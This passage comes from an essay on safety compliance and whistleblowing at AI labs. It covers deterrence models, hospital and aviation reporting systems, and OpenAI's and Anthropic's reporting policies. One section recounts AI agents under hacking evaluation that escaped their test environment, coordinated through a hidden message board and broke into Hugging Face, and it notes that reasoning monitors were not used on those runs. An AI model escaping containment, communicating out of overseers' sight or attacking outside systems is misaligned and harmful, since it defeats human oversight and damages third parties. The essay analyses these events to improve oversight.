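The surveys show that these engineers felt pressure, but not how many approvals it changed. Schedule pressure still seems the best explanation for the strain on them, since few can have doubted that aircraft safety rules deserved respect. Penalties seem the next best explanation, because the people who wanted the aircraft finished also influenced the engineers' careers.

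Two later cases at Boeing's factories show that different kinds of breaches can look similar in the records. In 2024, Boeing told its staff that several people working on the 787 had skipped a required test and recorded it as complete. They must have known that the record was false, so the threat of being caught could have influenced them.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had created the record that Boeing required for the removal, so no inspector knew to check the panel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Harsher punishment would have done little to improve compliance among workers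 who didn't understand when the procedure applied.

### Telling carelessness from cheating, and preventing both

Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment offers a way to tell careless mistakes from motivated ones. A careless student might report missing a goal she had reached as easily as reaching one she had missed. Among students told to do their best, the two errors were about equally common, but students with goals erred mostly in their own favour. A lab could repeat a sample of its evaluations and sort the mistakes the same way. If engineers make models look too dangerous about as often as too safe, they are probably tired or confused, but if nearly all the mistakes favour the launch, the lab has a problem with motives.

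Threats and respect for the rules can't do much about a forgotten step. They may help a little by making people pay more attention, as the hospital badges presumably did, but compliance still fell over the shift even when staff wore the badges. Dai suggested reminding staff of important secondary tasks towards the end of a shift, but a lab could do better with an automatic stop.

In the running example, the release system could give every version of a model an identifying code calculated from its weights. Each evaluation result would carry the code of the version tested, and the system would block the release of any model whose code didn't match. Because the engineer changed the model after testing it, the codes would differ, and the launch would have to wait until the evaluation was rerun, whether she had forgotten the rerun or hoped to avoid it. OpenAI's automatic pauses for unanswered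 alerts use the same principle.

A weak test satisfies such a stop as well as a thorough one does. The stop also needs an override for emergencies and software faults, which a team near a deadline will want to use. If the team's own manager can approve the override, that manager will face the same pressure. Someone outside the launch team should have to approve each override and record the reason.

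Spare time in the schedule reduces the gain from breaking the rule. Skipping the rerun is worth $50,000 to the engineer because the rerun would delay the launch. If the schedule already includes two days for late tests, skipping it saves her only some effort, worth perhaps $5,000. She will then rerun the test even if her expected loss from skipping it is $5,000 and her sense of obligation has fallen to $1,000. No automatic stop can check whether she tests carefully, but spare time helps with that too, because she no longer has to rush and someone rested can look at her results.

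Adding two spare days to every release delays it, and a competitor may use that time. Managers will also be tempted to fill the days with last-minute improvements to the model, which would then need more tests. The days will probably remain available until the end of the schedule only if the safety team decides how to use them.

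## Whether fear or trust brings safety problems to light

An automatic stop can catch a missing test rerun, but usually only someone who knows the work will notice a careless one. Suppose a colleague sees that an engineer tested the model with a few weak prompts and filed the reassuring score. The lab can fix this only if the colleague tells someone, and he may lose a friend, his manager's goodwill or his job for doing so.

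### What the reporter risks

The deterrence formula needs changing for him. Let v be what it is worth to him, in money, to see the problem fixed, and q the chance that his report gets it fixed. Let r be the chance that someone retaliates, and R what he would lose. He reports when

q × v > r × R

In a hypothetical case, an employee is deciding whether to report a flawed test. Fixing the test is worth $60,000 to him, and he thinks the lab would act on half of such reports. He sees a 5% chance of losing his job for reporting it, and he has $1 million in unvested shares.

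| Situation | Value of reporting (q × v) | Expected retaliation (r × R) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30,000 | $50,000 | Stays silent |
| An anonymous channel cuts the chance of retaliation to 2% | $30,000 | $20,000 | Reports |
| The lab acts on nine reports in ten | $54,000 | $50,000 | Reports |
| The lab doubles the engineer's penalty, and he can't bear to get her fired (v falls to $40,000) | $20,000 | $50,000 | Stays silent |

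A lab can therefore get more reports by protecting the people who report problems or by acting on what they tell it, and threatening the engineer more severely does neither of these things.

Whistleblowers in other industries mostly seem to have acted for moral reasons, but many had to overcome a fear of retaliation or a suspicion that nobody would act on what they reported. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, followed six people who went public about AI. Three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, one still works for the company concerned, and another won in court but can't find a job.

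### Hospital units that admitted more mistakes

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, found that fear can make a workplace look safer than it is. Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units of two hospitals. Over about six months, investigators counted errors using patients' charts and what staff told them. Staff also completed a questionnaire about their manager and team.

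Units that rated their managers and colleagues highly tended to have more detected errors, though Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer. The highest rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest. She began to suspect that the good teams were admitting more mistakes rather than making more. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results then observed the units and interviewed nurses. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their detected error rates. Nurses in the more open units treated errors as normal to discuss, while some nurses in other units said their managers treated them as guilty.

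Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors had gone undetected. Edmondson could show that the error counts were a bad way to compare the units, but not that the open units were safer for patients.

A lab that counts reported problems could misjudge which teams are safer. Suppose one team runs ten weak tests in a year and reports eight of them, while another runs twenty and reports two. If managers reward the team with fewer reports, they will reward the worse team, and the other will learn to report less.

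### Limited immunity for pilots

American aviation kept its penalties and still persuaded pilots to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

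The FAA started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names before sharing the lessons.

A pilot who files a report within ten days of a breach can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the breach another way, though the FAA may still record a violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate breaches, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed around two million reports, so the system is popular, although immunity gives them a selfish reason to use it. It is hard to tell how many accidents the system has prevented because there is no comparable country without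 such a system.

Suppose the engineer forgot the rerun and realizes this a week after the release. If confessing could cost her job, she may well keep quiet while the public uses an untested model. With an immunity like the pilots', she can report it and the lab can run the test. The immunity doesn't apply if she skipped the rerun on purpose, so the penalty for cheating stays the same.

Deciding whether she forgot is the hard part. NASA doesn't have to, because it doesn't punish anyone. A lab that both receives the reports and imposes the penalties will have more trouble convincing staff that they can safely confess.

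### Hotlines, rewards and duties

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch associated a fairly large increase in reports (one standard deviation) with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over three years.

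Well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, so the hotline itself may not be what reduces lawsuits. But the study is evidence against treating a lack of hotline reports as good news.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared legal ways of getting employees to report illegal conduct at work. More than 2,000 American employees read about such conduct. Depending on the version they read, the law offered a reward for reporting, protected people from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, or fined people who stayed silent. The employees then predicted what they and others would do.

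No approach worked best for everyone. People who found the conduct seriously wrong didn't need much money to report it, and a reward sometimes made them less willing. Money mattered more to people who thought the conduct less serious. The employees also thought that others would care more about money than they did. These were predictions about imagined situations, but the pattern resembles the one for penalties, which also mattered most to people with weak moral objections.

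If this applies to labs, protecting staff who report problems may be enough to make someone report the theft of a model's weights, because nearly everyone there would be appalled by it. But a weak evaluation of a minor model may seem too trivial to be worth the awkwardness of reporting a colleague. A clear duty to report could help in such cases, partly because staff could tell the engineer responsible that they had to report it.

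Punishing staff who fail to report a breach is riskier than only requiring them to report it. The penalty gives staff a reason to report at once, but anyone who hesitates for a month has then broken a rule too, and has a reason to keep hiding it.

### OpenAI's old exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason to stay silent. It asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

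For Kokotajlo, r × R was potentially close to $2 million. Few people value speaking freely that highly, so his refusal is poor evidence about what an ordinary employee would have done.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The following month, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop staff from doing so, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns.

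OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality agreements can still limit what people say in public. Staff who remember the terms it dropped may be more sceptical of its new promises.

### The two companies' channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from January 12, 2026, and replaced a three-page version from 2024. In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives the whistleblowing policy's main terms. Anthropic revised that policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version in March.

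| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers; in the EU, also former staff, applicants and suppliers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| What about | Any misconduct, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| To whom | Managers, HR, Legal, Security or Compliance for misconduct; Compliance for safety concerns that normal discussion hasn't settled | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about him (December version) |
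| Anonymity | An anonymous line that allows messages both ways | An outside company's anonymous reporting tool |
| Investigation | Formal for misconduct; a less formal review for safety concerns | Investigators need no approval from management* |
| Outside reporting | To any public authority, without telling OpenAI | Broadly protected* |
| Enforcement | Discipline for anyone who retaliates, up to dismissal | Discipline for anyone who retaliates,* plus internal and external reviews of the policy |

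The entries with an asterisk come from what Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 about its reporting system as a whole, before it published this policy.

OpenAI counts an intentional breach of an AI safety policy as misconduct, but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among its examples of a safety concern. The distinction matters because the colleague in the example can see that a test is missing, but not whether the engineer meant to skip it.

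If Compliance treats a report as an allegation of misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days unless there are special circumstances.

The policy sets no deadlines if Compliance treats his report as a safety concern. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that it is not "a formal investigation". Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the company made a business decision and consulted the appropriate people, and close the matter.

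OpenAI has a sensible reason for using informal reviews. Researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a test is good enough, and formally investigating each disagreement would make everyone defensive. An informal review is closer to what happened in Edmondson's open units. But it helps little when the right people had the right information and chose to go ahead, as executives reportedly did despite the security warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

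The policy's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as a pattern of isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could present retaliation as either. For complaints about retaliation, harassment or discrimination, OpenAI may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. A bad performance review or a smaller grant of shares could easily come after that check.

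OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the revised version has no such ban, although OpenAI promises that it can't use the anonymous line's technical data to identify anyone. Technical protection does little for someone on a team of four who reports something only those four could have seen, because their manager can guess who it was.

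At Anthropic, the choice of who receives reports may discourage employees from making them. An employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a bad risk assessment would ordinarily have to tell him so. Reports about the officer's conduct go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic might still handle these reports well, but an employee deciding whether to risk making one can't know that in advance.

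Anthropic's February revision added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route may prove more useful, because someone who isn't sure that a change to a model was "significant" can ask without accusing a colleague. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

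Both companies give staff little freedom to go to the press. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and its policy lists media leaks as misconduct. According to the policy's EU appendix, European law may protect someone who goes public after the company and the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent.

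Neither company has a court to enforce its promises. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an internal policy gives employees no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them. An employee who suffers retaliation will probably have to rely on the law.

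### Outside scores

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. These are the results for five of the eight companies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
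| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies did well on letting people report problems but badly on what happens after a report. In the colleague's formula, they had worked on r, the chance of retaliation, but had done much less to convince staff that q, the chance that a report gets a problem fixed, was high. No company had an appeal process, and none promised to watch for retaliation for a year after closing a case.

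These scores predate both current policies. OpenAI's new deadlines would presumably raise its score for investigation, at least for misconduct.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has newer scores for the provisions specific to AI safety. Anthropic got 10, Google DeepMind 9, Meta 8 and OpenAI 6. OpenAI lost most of its points on two items, scoring 2 for protecting people who report that the company misled evaluators or the public, and 0 for protecting reports to specialist AI safety bodies. The zero seems harsh, since OpenAI's policy covers reports to any public agency that can lawfully receive them. Still, an employee might not know whether a government AI safety institute qualifies.

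Meta's score of 8 shows that a policy score can be a poor measure of a company's conduct. The institute found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and that she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy in detail and found that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company, and praises it for treating safety concerns separately and for giving Compliance a larger role and company lawyers a smaller one. It also credits OpenAI for setting deadlines, though these apply only to misconduct. The remaining gaps AIWI lists include the lack of an appeal, unclear independence from executives, and no published measures of whether the system works.

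Anthropic has promised a little more on that last point. It says it will monitor compliance with its policy and use internal and external reviews, and it has shared some information about use of the channel. AIWI wants regular figures on how many reports a company receives, how many people choose to be anonymous and how many leave after reporting. Edmondson's study is a reason not to treat a low number of reports as a success, but the share of people who stay anonymous would be a rough guide to how afraid staff are.

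### What the law adds

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting that it has broken the law. They are also protected when they report that they have reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

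Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute, and that the uncertainty itself serves as a warning to everyone still at the company.

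SB 53 helps somewhat here. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. This lowers R in the colleague's formula, because he has a better chance of winning compensation.

The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly nor the quarterly updates, though AIWI notes the company may provide them anyway.

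Critics object that the law covers too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that existing laws can also exclude people who work with a lab as volunteers.

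SB 53's whistleblower protections probably cover an employee who runs evaluations, but may not cover an engineer who maintains the servers and notices that a required test is missing. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer, since it covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. But if only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the test, and not the framework the company adopted under SB 53, the engineer may have no legal violation to report.

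The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass such protections in August 2026. Existing federal laws help in some cases, such as when a company misleads its investors. But the Supreme Court has ruled that one of the main ones, the Dodd-Frank Act, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not those who have told only their employer.

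That ruling puts employees in an awkward position, because companies ask them to report internally first and most of them do. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of whistleblower award recipients had first gone to their employer, as had the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show how much reporting internally raises the risk of retaliation, and a company can't retaliate over a report it never hears about. Even so, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first seems sound for anything serious.

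Europe offers broader protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, former employees, job applicants and people who help someone report. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* gives August 2, 2026, as the date the directive would begin to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU opened a secure reporting tool for AI concerns in November 2025. But most frontier lab staff work in the United States, where these rules will rarely help them.

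### Whether staff trust the channels

A good policy lowers the risk of reporting only for people who know about it and believe it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most of the frontier company insiders AIWI interviewed and surveyed didn't know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.

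Some who did know about the official channels thought that using one would be pointless or a trap. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former insider claimed that managers automatically found out which employees had taken training on how to report, which would make even taking the training risky.

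This is the best available evidence about what lab staff think, but it is weak. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried about their employer. The interviews and survey also came before OpenAI's 2026 policy and Anthropic's published one, so they can't show whether either policy has helped. AIWI has since launched an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what stops employees of six companies from speaking up. AIWI doesn't plan to compare the companies, so even good results may not show which policy works better.

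Leaks to journalists are a cruder sign. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. Some may have tried internal channels first, as most of the named whistleblowers AIWI has studied did. Others may have trusted a reporter more than their own Compliance team. Nobody knows how many problems the labs fixed quietly after an internal report, because no lab regularly publishes such figures.

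Staff probably learn more from how a company treats its critics than from the wording of its policy. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish these policies. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may well have influenced their former colleagues more than anything the company had written in January.

The Future of Life Institute has proposed a test of trust in which at least 70% of a company's staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its July evidence on nine companies includes no such survey.

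A lab could also test behaviour directly. It could tell staff that it will occasionally plant a flawed evaluation in the release files of a model it has no plans to release, and then count how many people who open the file report the flaw. Unlike Edmondson, the lab would know how many flaws there were to find. If people found flaws and said nothing, the test could reveal that, whereas a hotline records only what people report.

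## What the labs' own record shows

Evidence from hospitals, banks and aircraft factories is only a rough guide to AI labs. Evidence from the labs is more relevant, but there is much less of it. It consists mainly of a few events in 2026, most of them at OpenAI, that became public because something went wrong or someone left.

Each of the four views leads to different expectations about what staff will do.

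| View | When nobody is checking | When someone notices a danger | When a rival moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Staff cut corners if they gain by it | They report it only if silence looks riskier than speaking | They cut more corners, unless checks or penalties increase too |
| Legitimacy | Staff who accept the policy follow it anyway | They report it to uphold the policy, unless they trust leaders to have dealt with it | They keep following the policy as long as they respect it |
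| Both together | Most staff comply, and checks restrain the rest | They report it if they feel safe and expect a fair response | They comply if penalties and obligation together outweigh the gain |
| Leaders and competition | Staff do as much as the schedule allows | They report it, and leaders decide whether to act | Leaders loosen the policy, and staff follow the looser version |

Outsiders can't see what staff do when nobody is checking, so public events are poor evidence on the first column. The two views' predictions also overlap. If a lab's engineers ran every required test during a race, they might have feared an audit, respected the policy or just had enough time. An event helps distinguish the views only if it reveals something about why people acted as they did.

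### Decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an improvised board inside the company's systems since May. Staff found signs of trouble several times before the attack, and OpenAI's technical report gives dates for what they saw and did.

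| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | Unclear |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board during a hacking evaluation | Advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | A crashed server, and signs that someone or something had taken control of it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding it |
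| July 7 | The rebuilt server, with the known weaknesses blocked | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| July 19 | Another alert | Stopped the evaluation, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

By July 19 it was too late to prevent most of the damage, which the agents had done between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

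Fear of speaking up doesn't explain the decision on June 27. A monitoring tool had raised the alarm, so nobody had to take a risk by reporting anything, and the responders worked out roughly what the agents were doing. Fear could have played a part in May, since OpenAI's report leaves open whom the team told and why the news went no further.

Staff took the server offline on July 5, the day they found the problem, and had told its maker about the flaw by July 6. Indifferent staff would probably have just restarted it.

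The best-supported explanation is that staff failed to recognise the danger. The responders in June knew about the board but apparently didn't see it as a reason to stop. An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be hacking. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board, yet OpenAI says that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the July crash. Those leaders fixed a security flaw without realising that the agents were also working together.

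Pressure may explain the restart. The evaluations resumed two days after staff found that someone else had been controlling the server. Months earlier, executives had reportedly told two worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible. But there is no public evidence of what the people who approved the restart were thinking, and they may have believed they had fixed the problem.

Pressure could also help explain why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning as they work. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. A monitor that only reads shouldn't affect that measurement much, though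 it does use computing power. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing the problem as a misunderstanding rather than as haste. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for an independent analysis, but only of July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They therefore didn't examine the decisions in May and June or the response to the crash. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

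### Why nobody had to break a rule

None of these decisions clearly broke a rule. After the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Those promises suggest that OpenAI had partly left these matters to judgment. Deterrence and legitimacy both explain why people obey or disobey a rule, so neither explains much about these decisions.

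The formula for reporting (q × v > r × R) can still show how fear and failure to recognise a danger might combine to keep an employee silent. Suppose preventing a real escape would be worth $1 million to him, but he sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a strange message is the start of one, so fixing the problem (v) is worth $1,000 to him. If the lab acts on half of such reports, q × v is $500. If he would lose $1 million in unvested shares along with his job, a 0.1% chance of losing the job is an expected loss (r × R) of $1,000, so he says nothing. If he thought the chance of an escape was 10%, q × v would be $50,000, and he would speak up even if he saw a 4% chance of losing his job, an expected loss of $40,000.

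A lab's staff could therefore have almost no fear of reporting problems and still report none. In that case, teaching staff to recognize signs of danger would help more than better protection for people who report problems.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's rockets after earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, and people gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the launch had mostly followed the rules. Not For Private Gain, which thinks the attack on Hugging Face was probably foreseeable and avoidable, quotes an OpenAI employee who said related incidents had "been happening for a while". If staff had seen agents misbehave many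 times without serious harm, one more case may not have looked like a warning. Outsiders can't judge how reasonable the June decision was without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. That day's alert was accurate, so the new rule would have required a pause if the company had rated the alert as one of the most severe. An engineer who pauses a run over a false alarm can also tell an annoyed manager that the rule required it.

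This record gives mixed support to the view that leaders and competition decide. Two employees' early warnings reached executives and changed little, which fits that view. July fits less well, because the leaders handling the crash apparently didn't know what some of their staff had seen. Leaders can't override a warning they never receive, although they are responsible for whether the company has a reliable way to pass warnings on.

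### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In social media posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, all three have since given accounts of what the company told them.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
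|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Alignment tests, and talks with other companies about keeping models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Helped lead the work on safety cases | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

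OpenAI said publicly that it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. In a statement quoted by Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

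Balesni called the firings "pretextual", meaning that the stated reason hid the real one. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording seems to imply that the work with the evaluators was part of the problem, which is at least consistent with what Korbak says he heard. Korbak also says he got no details and nothing in writing. METR declined to comment to NPR.

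Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can use a real but minor breach to get rid of a critic. The best test of whether the breach was a pretext is how the company treated other people who did the same thing, and nobody outside OpenAI has that information. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential material or damaging the three people's reputations. But it could presumably have told each of them in writing what they had done.

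Wang's case would be the most worrying if her account is complete, because OpenAI would have dismissed her partly over a mistake she had reported herself. American aviation gives pilots limited immunity for reporting their own mistakes. But OpenAI says each of the three broke its policies more than once, which, if accurate, suggests that her account is incomplete.

In a similar, earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for comments. He also said the company told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo he had written about its poor security. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. The two disputes show that safety researchers are unusually exposed to accusations of leaking,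 because their work often involves outsiders. They don't prove retaliation, since a company with valuable secrets will sometimes have to dismiss people for sharing them.

### The effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang went further, saying that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". They can hear from friends at the company, but they are also parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the people who stayed.

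An unnamed research leader at OpenAI answered some of these worries in a memo to staff, which the company gave to NPR. The leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. But in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

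Fear among staff is harder to rule out. An employee considering a report can be deterred just by thinking that OpenAI might have retaliated. In the earlier example, a rise from 2% to 4% in his chance of losing his job would be enough to silence the colleague who noticed a flawed test. Three abrupt dismissals with no published details could easily cause a change of that size.

The dismissals probably deterred staff from being careless with confidential information, since the penalty was severe and visible. But if they also made staff wary of discussing problems with outsiders, they may have weakened another part of the company's safety work. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such guidance would help even if every dismissal was justified.

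How the company carried out the dismissals also matters to the legitimacy account, because Tyler's research suggests that employees judge an authority by whether it gives people reasons and a hearing. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By their account, the three researchers got very little in the way of reasons or a hearing, and nobody asked them about an allegation circulating inside the company about a memo shared at board level. Their colleagues can't check this account, but OpenAI has given the public little information to weigh against it.

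### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

A few weeks earlier, in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several people who still worked there endorsed his concerns. NPR reported that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to the resignation that month of an Anthropic researcher, apparently Coxon. If so, an incident at one lab contributed to a resignation at another.

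Coxon's colleagues took a bigger risk than he did because they still had jobs to lose. Their support suggests that at least some Anthropic staff didn't expect serious retaliation for criticising the company in public. It is less clear that Anthropic treats critics better than OpenAI does, because the people who endorsed Coxon's concerns were expressing an opinion, while OpenAI accused its three researchers of mishandling information. OpenAI's staff had also criticised their employer openly. After some objected to a pro-AI political group that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding, he dropped plans to give it another $25 million.

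The people who spoke up may not be typical either. Curi reports that the best AI researchers are so scarce that their pay packages can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great leverage over their employers. A famous researcher can criticise the chief executive and expect to find another job within weeks. An engineer who checks release files, or a contractor, may have much less freedom, and no public letter shows how safe they feel speaking up.

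Coxon's supporters also don't fit a simple version of the legitimacy account. They evidently didn't think that working for Anthropic obliged them to defer to its leaders about safety, but they may still have followed its safety policy. People who complain that a company is too careless are probably more likely than average to run its safety tests properly, because they agree with the purpose of the tests. A lab that treated public criticism as a sign of poor discipline could remove some of its most careful staff.

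### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

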